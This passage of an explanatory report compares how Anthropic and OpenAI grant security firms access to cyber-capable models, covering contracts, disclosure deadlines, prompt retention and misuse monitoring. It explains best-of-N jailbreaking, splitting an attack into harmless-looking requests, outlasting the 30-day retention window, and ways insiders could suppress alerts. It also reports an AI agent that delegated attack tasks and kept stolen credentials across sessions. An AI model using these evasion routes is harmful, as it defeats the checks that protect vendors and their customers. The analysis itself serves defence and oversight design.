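The company would have a better defence against a similar claim from Anthropic. Its indemnity to Anthropic covers misuse by the company or its users, and a thief is arguably neither. However, another clause makes the company responsible for all activity under its account, so the outcome would be uncertain. The company also owes less to the extent that Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of the law caused the claim. OpenAI's addendum had no such exception.

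If the company and Anthropic disagreed about any of this, they would have 45 days to settle it between themselves. After that, either could take the dispute to binding arbitration, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK and in San Francisco for everyone else.

Under the same contract, it matters who owns the scanned code. If the accounting software company uploaded its supplier's payment library and the supplier sued Anthropic, the company would have to cover the claim, with no cap on the amount, because the claim would concern data it had submitted.

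### Using the models to serve customers

Both vendors limit ordinary participants to internal work. The work a security firm can get permission to do for its clients depends on how much contact the client has with the model. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the client receives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. | Open to applications |
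| Constrained product | A product for defensive work. The client uses it but can't direct the model or see its raw output. | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as a product that lets the client prompt the model | Not yet available |

A penetration-testing firm runs a managed service if its testers use Claude to examine a client's network and then send the client a report they have checked. A constrained product might scan a client's code each night and show a fixed list of flaws with severity ratings. If the firm added a chat window where the client could ask the model to write an exploit, the product would become unconstrained, and Anthropic would not currently allow it.

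A firm applying to offer a managed service explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without approval.

Small firms can run into this rule by accident. Access on Anthropic's Team plans covers every user, so a firm on such a plan can't set aside a separate area for client work. It has to wait for approval before serving any clients from that account.

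A company that hires outside testers can't lend them its own access either. The testing firm has to apply to Anthropic itself.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, called the Daybreak Partner Program. Ordinary Daybreak customers may not use their access for security services they offer to others, or for product features that pass on outsiders' requests. Firms that want to do this can apply to the program. A partner can either build approved capabilities into a product with a limited set of tasks and "curated outputs", or have its trained staff operate the model and give clients the results. Partners include Cisco, Sophos, EY and PwC, and Pipeline reports that their customers do not get access to the model.

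### Secrecy in Project Glasswing

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, its confidentiality terms restricted what partners could share about their findings. The companies had reasons to want secrecy. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched at launch, as Rep. Latta's office noted in a letter on AI-discovered flaws. Partners also worried that attackers would target them and wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings, according to Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*.

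Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected that the terms left other organisations exposed. His letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to warn smaller organisations that run similar software, since many of them would never get access to the model or couldn't afford to use it. He accepted some vetting of the recipients. He also urged OpenAI to let members of Trusted Access share serious findings with trusted organisations and government agencies.

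Anthropic loosened the terms in May. It told partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, best practices, tools or code from the project at their discretion. They could share these with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms. A partner could therefore warn another hospital about a flaw, but it couldn't publish instructions for attacking software before the maintainer had a chance to fix it.

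Gottheimer had described the restriction as a non-disclosure agreement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Babu that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections. The spokesperson disputed the name of the document and who wanted it, but not that the restrictions existed.

It is also unclear how much the letter influenced the change. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office presented the new terms as a response to it. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that the change came on 18 May, the day Gottheimer released the letter. But according to Babu, Anthropic had begun telling partners the week before. Anthropic could have received the letter before its release or already been planning the change.

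Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the partners, used this new freedom that same Monday. It published an account of its work with Mythos Preview and invited other security teams to compare notes, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*.

Anthropic's ordinary business contract protects the customer's secrets more than Anthropic's. It treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must protect but the customer may publish. It also lets Anthropic publicly name a business as a customer unless the business opts out. A company that fears becoming a target, as some Glasswing partners did, should opt out before its trial begins.

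### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a software flaw privately to the maintainer and allowing time for a fix before making the flaw public. The finder confirms that the flaw is real, then sends the maintainer a description and, if possible, a way to reproduce it. After the maintainer releases a patch, the finder publishes the flaw so that users know to update.

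Many finders also set a deadline, after which they publish the vulnerability even without a patch. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer, and publication warns users who would otherwise keep running vulnerable software, but it also alerts attackers.

Anthropic has given maintainers 90 days before it discloses a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortens this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. The new deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

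Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw to a maintainer on 4 January. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the case would run as follows:

- If the maintainer hasn't replied by 19 January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
- If there is still no patch on 3 February, Anthropic aims to publish. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, until 17 February.
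- If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but it would generally hold back the full technical details until 19 February so that users have time to update.

Under the old policy, the maintainer would have had until 4 April. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days, with up to seven more if the maintainer needs them.

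Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's judgement of how serious a flaw is, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. This could tempt an overworked maintainer to play down a flaw, though Anthropic can overrule the rating in exceptional cases.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the shorter deadlines. AI models can help maintainers write fixes faster, and when one model finds a flaw, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too. If attackers may find the flaw within weeks, keeping it private for long protects users less. Anthropic said it was seeing more of these repeat discoveries but didn't publish a rate, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is the right length.

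Maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as fast as they are reported. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. It has promised to suggest a fix where it can and to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. It will also negotiate a different schedule for some software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

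The deadlines depend on Anthropic keeping its promise to publish, and it hasn't always done so. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched a public dashboard of its findings, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, with 168 more due in the next 30 days. VulnCheck also complained that the policy appeared to contradict itself about when Anthropic would publish. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some high- and critical-severity flaws past the deadline, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

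OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing flaws. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports them privately and usually publishes them only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently. It may also alert government cybersecurity agencies. OpenAI gives maintainers more flexibility than Anthropic does, but the software's users can't know when they will learn of a flaw.

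Both policies apply to flaws that the vendors discover. A participant that finds a flaw in someone else's software has to agree on a disclosure schedule with the maintainer or follow the maintainer's rules. If it finds a flaw in its own software, neither policy requires it to tell anyone.

### Publishing the results of a trial

A company may want to publish both the flaws the tool finds and how well it performs. Anthropic's general restrictions on use do not forbid customers to publish test results, though they do forbid reverse engineering its services or using them to build competing products. The customer also owns the outputs. If the customer sends Anthropic its evaluation as feedback, Anthropic may use that feedback without owing anything in return.

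Anthropic's clause on beta services doesn't restrict publication either. But Anthropic can add terms for each restricted programme, which participants must accept before they get access. A company that plans to publish should look for a confidentiality clause in those added terms, since Glasswing's restrictions were in the partners' own agreements. OpenAI's August addendum had no clause on publishing findings or test results, although it was part of a longer services agreement.

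Customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google must also follow that cloud provider's policies and agreements. For Trusted Access on Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI applies a separate version of its services agreement. A company that wants to publish a comparison of the tools should also check these documents, including any terms for preview services, before it starts the trial.

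## How long prompts and outputs are kept, and who may read them

A contract can treat a company's code as confidential and still let the vendor store it. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts to be stored for what it calls Covered Models, which it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. By early December the list had six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Mythos and of Claude Fable, the public model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the rule changed nothing for organisations without zero data retention (ZDR). Organisations with ZDR could no longer use the newest models without letting someone keep their prompts.

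### One prompt under Anthropic's rules

Suppose a company that makes accounting software has Red Team Access and uses Claude Mythos 5.2 directly from Anthropic. On 1 December, one of its testers pastes in the code that handles customer logins and asks whether an outsider could get past it. The model replies that anyone can reset another user's password, and explains how. The prompt contains proprietary code, and the output describes an unfixed flaw.

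Anthropic stores prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, according to its *Covered Models*. During that time, automated safety systems check the stored text for harmful content. If they flag nothing, Anthropic automatically deletes the exchange at about the end of the 30 days.

Until then, no Anthropic employee can read the exchange by default, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Only a small group of approved reviewers can reach it, through "a controlled access path", and Anthropic logs each time they do. Anthropic gives a flag from the automated systems as one example of what can lead to a review, but doesn't say what else could.

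A flag also lets Anthropic keep a session for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*, so the description of the password flaw could remain in storage until December 2028. Anthropic also keeps data for longer than 30 days during a safety investigation or when the law requires it.

Security testers' prompts probably get flagged more often than other customers' prompts, because a request to break into a login system looks like an attack whoever sends it. The prompts that reveal most about a company's security flaws may therefore be the ones Anthropic is most likely to keep for two years and show to a reviewer. Approval for Red Team Access relaxes some of the filters, but Anthropic doesn't say on its help pages how often approved testers' work still gets flagged.

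The 30-day period doesn't apply to every copy, either. If the tester uploads the code through Anthropic's Files API, which stores documents for the model to use later, the file normally stays there until someone deletes it. If a company can retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, Anthropic keeps them for six years unless the company has set its own period or the session runs under ZDR. If the tester uses the `/bug` command to report a problem, Anthropic keeps that session's transcript for five years, according to its *Data policies* as of May 2026.

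### The clause that overrides zero data retention

Anthropic's service terms allow it to retain and review inputs, outputs and other data about a customer's use of Covered Models. This "supersedes any modified retention commitments (e.g., ZDR) provided by Anthropic", so a company that negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) in 2025 can't rely on that promise when it uses Mythos 5.2.

The clause sets no time limit, but Anthropic's help pages give the 30-day period and the conditions for human review. Anthropic could lengthen the period without changing the clause, so a company that needs a firm limit would have to ask for one in its own contract.

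If an organisation with ZDR sends a request to a Covered Model, Anthropic's system rejects it until an administrator turns on 30-day retention for a workspace and accepts the terms. The organisation's other workspaces keep ZDR, so a company can put its security testing in one workspace and still use older models elsewhere without retention.

Anthropic requires retention for everyone enrolled in the Cyber Verification Program, whichever of the programme's models they use. This applies even to Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which aren't Covered Models.

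Some customers can get a temporary exemption. On 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic offered eligible organisations ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers only an organisation's own internal business applications, although the makers of some products built on Claude can extend it to their business customers. Anthropic means the exemption to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets them hold the monitoring data themselves, but it may change or withdraw the exemption before then. EFS entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

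An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program with ZDR for internal work. In April, the application form excluded organisations with ZDR.

Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check an exempt customer's requests, and Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years even with ZDR in place. If the accounting company had an exemption and a classifier flagged the question about its login code, Anthropic could store the question and the answer.

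### Why Anthropic wants to keep prompts

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks become visible only when someone compares many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If a system examined each request separately, the attack would look like a series of ordinary refusals and one acceptable request.

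But a vendor could catch this attack without storing any text, by counting how often a classifier blocks each account and investigating when the number jumps. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used a similar method on Bedrock in April 2026. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS looked for recurring behaviour in its classifiers' results but did not store prompts or outputs.

Counting flags works less well when an attacker divides the job into harmless-looking parts. The attacker might ask how a company's login service handles expired sessions, then ask for a script that sends many web requests, and then ask how to read a certain database format. If no classifier flags any of these prompts, the vendor needs their text, or at least a detailed summary of it, to see that they belong to one attack. This is the strongest reason to keep unflagged prompts.

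The parts may also come from different accounts. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. There is therefore still reason to monitor a customer's account after vetting the customer.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many attacks retention has caught that real-time filters missed, so outsiders can't tell how much the policy adds. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 30 days. An attacker could wait more than 30 days between requests, and Anthropic would have deleted the first request by the time the second arrived. A longer period would catch more of these attacks but leave more customer code in storage.

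Vendors differ in how much data they keep. According to a later edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when customers use most OpenAI models through Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic. Keeping only flagged traffic means storing far less of an honest customer's code, but nobody can later review the unflagged parts of an attack.

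### What customers object to

Many companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that they had difficulty using models that came with data retention. A bank that lets a new vendor store its data may have to notify its own customers and update its contracts with them. Other rules limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on the safety of a drug. A reviewer who opens one of these files may break those rules even if the data is deleted after 30 days.

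Two days after Fable 5 came out, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) described reports that Microsoft, one of Anthropic's distributors, had limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention policy.

Anthropic has largely accepted this objection. It worked with more than 100 customers to design EFS, under which no Anthropic employee needs to read flagged material.

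Security teams also have to consider theft of the vendor's copy. The faster the company fixes the flaw, the sooner a stolen copy becomes useless. If the accounting company repairs its password reset in ten days, a thief could use the stored description for ten days at most. If the repair takes 90 days, an unflagged copy is dangerous for about 30 days, until Anthropic deletes it, while a flagged copy could be dangerous for all 90.

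The company probably keeps its own list of unfixed flaws, so the vendor's copy gives thieves a second place to steal it from. The vendor's store is a more attractive target, though, because it holds material from many companies. It also contains source code, which stays valuable after the company has fixed the known flaws because a thief with a capable model could search it for more.

Anthropic offers eligible organisations extra protection, including encryption with keys that the customer manages. For a company that can get neither this protection nor an exemption, the choice depends on the code. It may be reasonable to let Anthropic hold the code of an ordinary web application for 30 days in return for a thorough test. That is harder to justify for a system whose flaws take a year to repair, such as software inside medical devices, especially since a flagged session can be stored for two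 years.

### The same model through four routes

Companies can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The retention requirement applies on every route, but the route determines which company holds the text and whose staff may read it. The table gives the default rules for Covered Models as of late November 2026.

| Route | Who holds the data | For how long | Whose staff may read it |
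|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS's |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google, which also shares it with Anthropic | Up to 30 days in the documentation, up to 60 in the contract | Google's, and possibly Anthropic's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |

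Amazon Bedrock's rules have changed the most. In April, AWS said that no person reviewed prompts or outputs and that it didn't share them with the models' makers. In June, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to choose a setting, `provider_data_share`, that AWS said allowed it to keep their data and share it with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that the model had no alternative setting.

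The analyst firm Securosis objected that this made Bedrock a "passthrough" and removed much of the reason to use it, because customers had paid for a neutral intermediary that kept their data inside AWS.

AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers now choose a setting called `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the text and does any human review itself, without sending the content to Anthropic. The old setting still works but no longer shares any data. This addresses Securosis's complaint about data leaving AWS, although AWS employees may now read material that nobody could read in April.

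On its abuse detection page, AWS limits human review of prompts and outputs to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but on its data retention page it states that it may review the data "on any request". A company with sensitive code should ask AWS which description applies.

If an AWS account is set to zero retention, Bedrock blocks requests to models that require storage. Administrators can also stop anyone in the organisation from choosing a weaker setting. If a company lets Bedrock send requests to other regions to find spare capacity, AWS stores the text in the region that processed it, so a European company's code could be stored somewhere it didn't expect.

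**Why the cyber programme is limited on Bedrock.** Anthropic says ordinary Bedrock customers can't join the Cyber Verification Program, even if they agree to have their prompts read, because Bedrock doesn't support human review. Customers exempt from retention can join, presumably because Anthropic doesn't require the review for them. The only Bedrock customers who can use the less restricted models are therefore those whose prompts Anthropic monitors least, though Anthropic has had another chance to assess them because it decides on these exemptions separately.

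Anthropic's explanation seems to conflict with AWS's statement that its staff may review flagged prompts, probably because AWS lists only the Fable models as requiring its review, while the Cyber Verification Program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Neither company gives this reason directly.

AWS says that Bedrock customers eligible for EFS will have ZDR through 31 December 2026, after which it will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. A company planning a trial for January 2027 shouldn't assume that its current exemption from retention will still apply.

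**Google.** Google Cloud stores all prompts and responses from Covered Models and runs automated checks on them. Its authorised employees may read flagged prompts. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers must also agree to share the data with Anthropic. Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud, so sharing may mean giving Anthropic access to the stored copy. Customers can't encrypt the stored data with their own keys.

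Google's documentation limits retention to 30 days, but the contract customers must accept, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, allows up to 60. The contract has a clause giving it precedence over Google's other terms if they conflict, so 60 days is the safer figure for a company to plan around, even if Google normally deletes the data sooner.

In August, Google Cloud listed the Cyber Verification Program as unsupported. By November it was available to customers who turned on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they used. Google can offer the program to ordinary customers, which Bedrock can't, because this sharing lets Anthropic see their data.

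Google may log prompts to its security model, the less restricted version of Gemini 4 Argon, for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. By default, Google's staff are not allowed to read the logs of customers with a negotiated master agreement, but a reviewer may read flagged prompts from customers on the standard online terms.

**Microsoft.** Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that when a company buys Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, Anthropic rather than Microsoft runs the model and is the data processor, handling the data on the customer's behalf. Microsoft advertises zero data retention (ZDR) for sensitive work on Foundry, but without an exemption it doesn't apply to Covered Models. A customer with ZDR has to create a separate Azure subscription to use these models.

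For the accounting company, Bedrock keeps the login code away from Anthropic but normally rules out the Cyber Verification Program. Google allows the program, but two companies are involved in monitoring. Buying directly from Anthropic or through Foundry leaves one company in charge of both the model and the stored text.

### OpenAI's separate approvals

Because OpenAI grants Daybreak access and ZDR separately, a company approved for Daybreak Red might still have its prompts stored under its ordinary settings. Another company might have ZDR but no access to the security models. Anyone planning a trial should get written confirmation of both for the project they intend to use.

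OpenAI lets an approved customer use GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention if the customer sets up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic requires data retention unless it has granted an exemption.

### Training on the data

Retention and training are separate questions. A vendor could keep a prompt for two years and never train a model on it. If it trains on a prompt and deletes the original a day later, the model might still reproduce parts of it.

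When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June, it said that it wouldn't use the retained data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety, as reported in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. In September it said that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission "and never will". Under the June promise, Anthropic can still use the data for safety, which might include improving the classifiers that detect misuse.

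Customers have no simple way to check these promises about what Anthropic does inside its own systems, or its promise to delete data. Zero data retention (ZDR) protects them better if either kind of promise is broken, because a vendor that stores nothing has much less to misuse later.

If an administrator turns on Development Partner Mode, Anthropic may also train models on whatever the organisation submits. The security team should check this setting before a trial, since another department may have turned it on for unrelated reasons.

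Individuals need to be more careful, because their plans have different rules. A bug bounty hunter can get Defense Access with a Pro or Max subscription, which Anthropic treats as a consumer plan. As of May, if a privacy setting was on, Anthropic trained new models on data from these accounts, including Claude Code sessions, and kept the data for five years instead of 30 days. A researcher who forgets to turn the setting off could contribute another company's unfixed flaw to the training data, and possibly break the bug bounty's confidentiality rules.

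### The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can stop a vendor from deleting data as planned, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers had sued it for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

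The order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI said the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers who used ZDR. The order therefore covered a small business that paid for a Team plan, even if it had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. The logs OpenAI had already saved remained available for the case, and it still had to preserve data from accounts the publishers had identified.

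If the accounting company had sent its login code to OpenAI's API on 1 June 2025 without ZDR, OpenAI would normally have deleted the resulting description of the flaw by early July, under its 30-day limit. Because of the order, OpenAI would still have had the description in September, and the end of the order didn't require OpenAI to delete it. With ZDR, OpenAI would have had no stored log to preserve.

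Anthropic's 30-day rule exposes customers to the same risk. A court can't order a company to preserve data it doesn't have, but if a customer gives up zero data retention (ZDR) to use Mythos 5.2, its prompts are stored, and a future order could require keeping them past 30 days. On Bedrock, AWS stores the prompts, so an order would probably have to be directed to AWS.

Vendors' contracts allow for such orders. OpenAI's data processing addendum, in effect since January 2026, requires it to return or delete a customer's data on request after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data. In that case, OpenAI must isolate the data and stop using it for other purposes. But the addendum defines customer data as personal data, and most source code contains little of that. A customer that wants the same protection for its code, or for a list of the code's flaws, needs to look for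 it in the main services agreement.

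## Monitoring when the customer holds the data

Attacks spread over many requests are the hardest to catch under zero data retention (ZDR). Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent took part in an operation against roughly 50 organisations. The agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a system that lets software search stored text for misuse while keeping the vendor's staff from reading it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September.

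### One attack under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose the accounting software company buys Claude directly from Anthropic and turns on all the EFS options, with storage in its own Amazon account. Someone steals a tester's login and splits an attack on the company into three harmless-looking requests, sent on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. Anthropic's real-time filters flag none of them, and the model answers all three.

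The prompts and responses go into the customer's cloud storage. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who may open the files and keeps the access log. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy, according to Pogorelec. A court order like the one against OpenAI in 2025 therefore couldn't make Anthropic preserve these requests.

Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the traffic, in which the oldest requests drop out as new ones come in. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. On Thursday they connect the three requests and create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The company's security team can collect the alert from the company's cloud storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that gathers alerts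 from the rest of the company's network.

The team opens the transcripts, sees that the tester was on holiday all week and disables the login. It then reports back to Anthropic, without any Anthropic employee having read the requests. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this reporting step.

By then the thief has all three answers. Anthropic says EFS doesn't change how the model behaves, so it helps a company notice an attack but doesn't block one.

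Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the rolling window. The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. If the accounting company deleted everything after two days, Monday's request would be gone before Thursday's arrived, and the software might not connect them. Anthropic could prevent this by setting a minimum retention period.

Customers turn on three parts of EFS separately: storage in their own account, encryption with their own keys, and fully automated review. If a company turns on only storage in its own account, Anthropic's reviewers may still be able to read flagged text. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of the three, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

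On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service for Claude, the cloud provider, rather than Anthropic, runs the safeguards, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

### The same attack under Private Safety Processing

If the thief had stolen a login for OpenAI's models, the first steps would be similar. The customer would store the text on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems would look for patterns across related requests. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

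When the software finds the pattern, the company receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI might learn that the account shows signs of a serious cyberattack, but not which system the thief asked about. It can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The company can investigate using its own records. If it disagrees with OpenAI's decision, it can appeal and choose to include some of the text.

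| | EFS, with all options on | PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in the second version |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who sees the flag | The customer's security team | The customer in full; OpenAI sees the category and severity |
| Who can investigate the text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
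| Who can cut off access | The customer or Anthropic | The customer or OpenAI |

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, on how the two companies differed in August. Gogia said Anthropic wanted enough of the text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

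OpenAI makes one exception for material it must report by law. If its software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image and a person reviews it, even under ZDR.

### When the culprit works for the customer

Both systems rely on the customer to investigate. This works well if the culprit is one tester among many. Suppose a tester at the accounting company uses Claude to attack a former employer. The Safety Case goes to the company's security team. Colleagues who know which tests the company has approved can quickly see that this wasn't one of them, which would be much harder for an Anthropic reviewer.

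When the customer holds the data, monitoring works badly if the culprit runs the security team. That person may be the first to see the Safety Case and could dismiss it as an authorised test. If they also control the storage, they could delete the transcripts.

Anthropic would still have the results of its safety classifiers, which it keeps even for customers with ZDR so that it can enforce its usage policy. It could notice an account whose requests often trigger the classifiers. But EFS is meant to catch attacks in which each request looks harmless, and those may rarely trigger them.

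OpenAI's design protects better against a dishonest manager because OpenAI gets its signal whether or not the customer reports anything. OpenAI could then suspend the account or ask someone else at the customer's company for an explanation.

A large company can reduce this risk by sending alerts to people who don't use the model and by having a different team control the storage and keys, but a firm with three employees probably can't.

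The worst case is a whole organisation that got access by fraud. Under EFS, its Safety Cases would go to the attackers, who could learn which behaviour the software detects and change their methods. Anthropic therefore still has to vet its customers carefully. According to the scheme's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic first confirms that an organisation is eligible, and filling in the form doesn't guarantee access.

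Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores its Safety Cases or stops the monitoring software from reading the storage. AWS has a clearer rule for Bedrock. If it detects a possible violation, it may email the account's contact address with questions, and it may suspend access if nobody answers. A company that uses Bedrock should therefore have someone read that mailbox.

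### Enforcing rules without the evidence

OpenAI, by contrast, can act without the customer's help but has very little information on which to base a decision. For example, an authorised penetration test and a real break-in can produce the same category and severity.

Most alerts about security testers would probably be false alarms. Suppose OpenAI's approved customers run 10,000 security projects in a year, ten of which are real attacks, and the software flags nine of the attacks and a fifth of the honest projects. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates.) OpenAI would receive 2,007 alerts, of which 1,998 would be false alarms. Suspending every flagged account would stop nine attacks but cut off 1,998 honest projects. Waiting for each customer to explain would give the attackers more time.

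An honest customer may also have to give up some privacy to win an appeal. If OpenAI suspends the accounting company over a test of its login code, the most convincing evidence is the test itself, which includes the code and perhaps an unfixed flaw. The company adopted PSP to keep this material from OpenAI's staff. It could offer a signed authorisation for the test instead, but OpenAI hasn't said whether that would be enough.

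A dishonest customer could send only the harmless parts of a conversation, or change the text before sending it. To detect this, OpenAI would need an independent record to compare with what the customer sent.

EFS avoids some of these false alarms because the people who review a flag can find out whether the company authorised the test, but it also gives them more work. Gogia said that ZDR moves the burden of forensic investigation to the customer instead of removing it. Gogia also pointed out that PSP isn't a forensic record and that OpenAI hasn't claimed it is. A company that adopts either system needs staff who can read an alert, find the matching transcripts and decide quickly whether an attack is under way.

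### Can outsiders check that nobody reads the text?

A customer that stores the data in its own account can check part of what the vendor does. The account's access log can show when the monitoring software opened a file, and the customer can withdraw the software's permission. But the log covers only activity in the customer's account, so it can't show whether the vendor's software made a copy or whether an employee looked at one.

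The text also passes through the vendor's systems before it reaches the customer's storage, because the model has to process a prompt to answer it. The customer relies on the vendor's word that it keeps no copy. Under the temporary ZDR exemption that came before EFS, Anthropic may still keep flagged sessions for up to two years. A company moving to EFS should get written confirmation that this retention no longer applies.

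When OpenAI stores the text, the customer's keys are the main protection. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys and so can't read the text. But its software has to read the text to find misuse, so it must be able to decrypt it somehow. An employee who could change that software might be able to make it reveal the text. A guarantee that staff can't read the text is therefore weaker than a guarantee that the vendor's systems can't, which no vendor that searches the text for misuse can offer.

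In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two technical ways to strengthen the first. Confidential computing runs software in a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets someone outside check which software is running there. If PSP used both, a customer could release its key only to a version of the software that experts had examined and found unable to show text to employees.

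Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Each update produces a new version that someone has to examine before customers can trust it. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention either technique, nor does Anthropic's announcement of EFS. A customer should check the technical documents for PSP before assuming that it has this protection.

Gogia considered the design entirely workable but saw verification as the hard part. Customers praise EFS in Anthropic's announcement, but many of them helped design it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer: "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them." Sharma can judge whether EFS meets the bank's needs, but his judgment isn't an independent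 test of what happens inside Anthropic.

### Where both systems stood in December 2026

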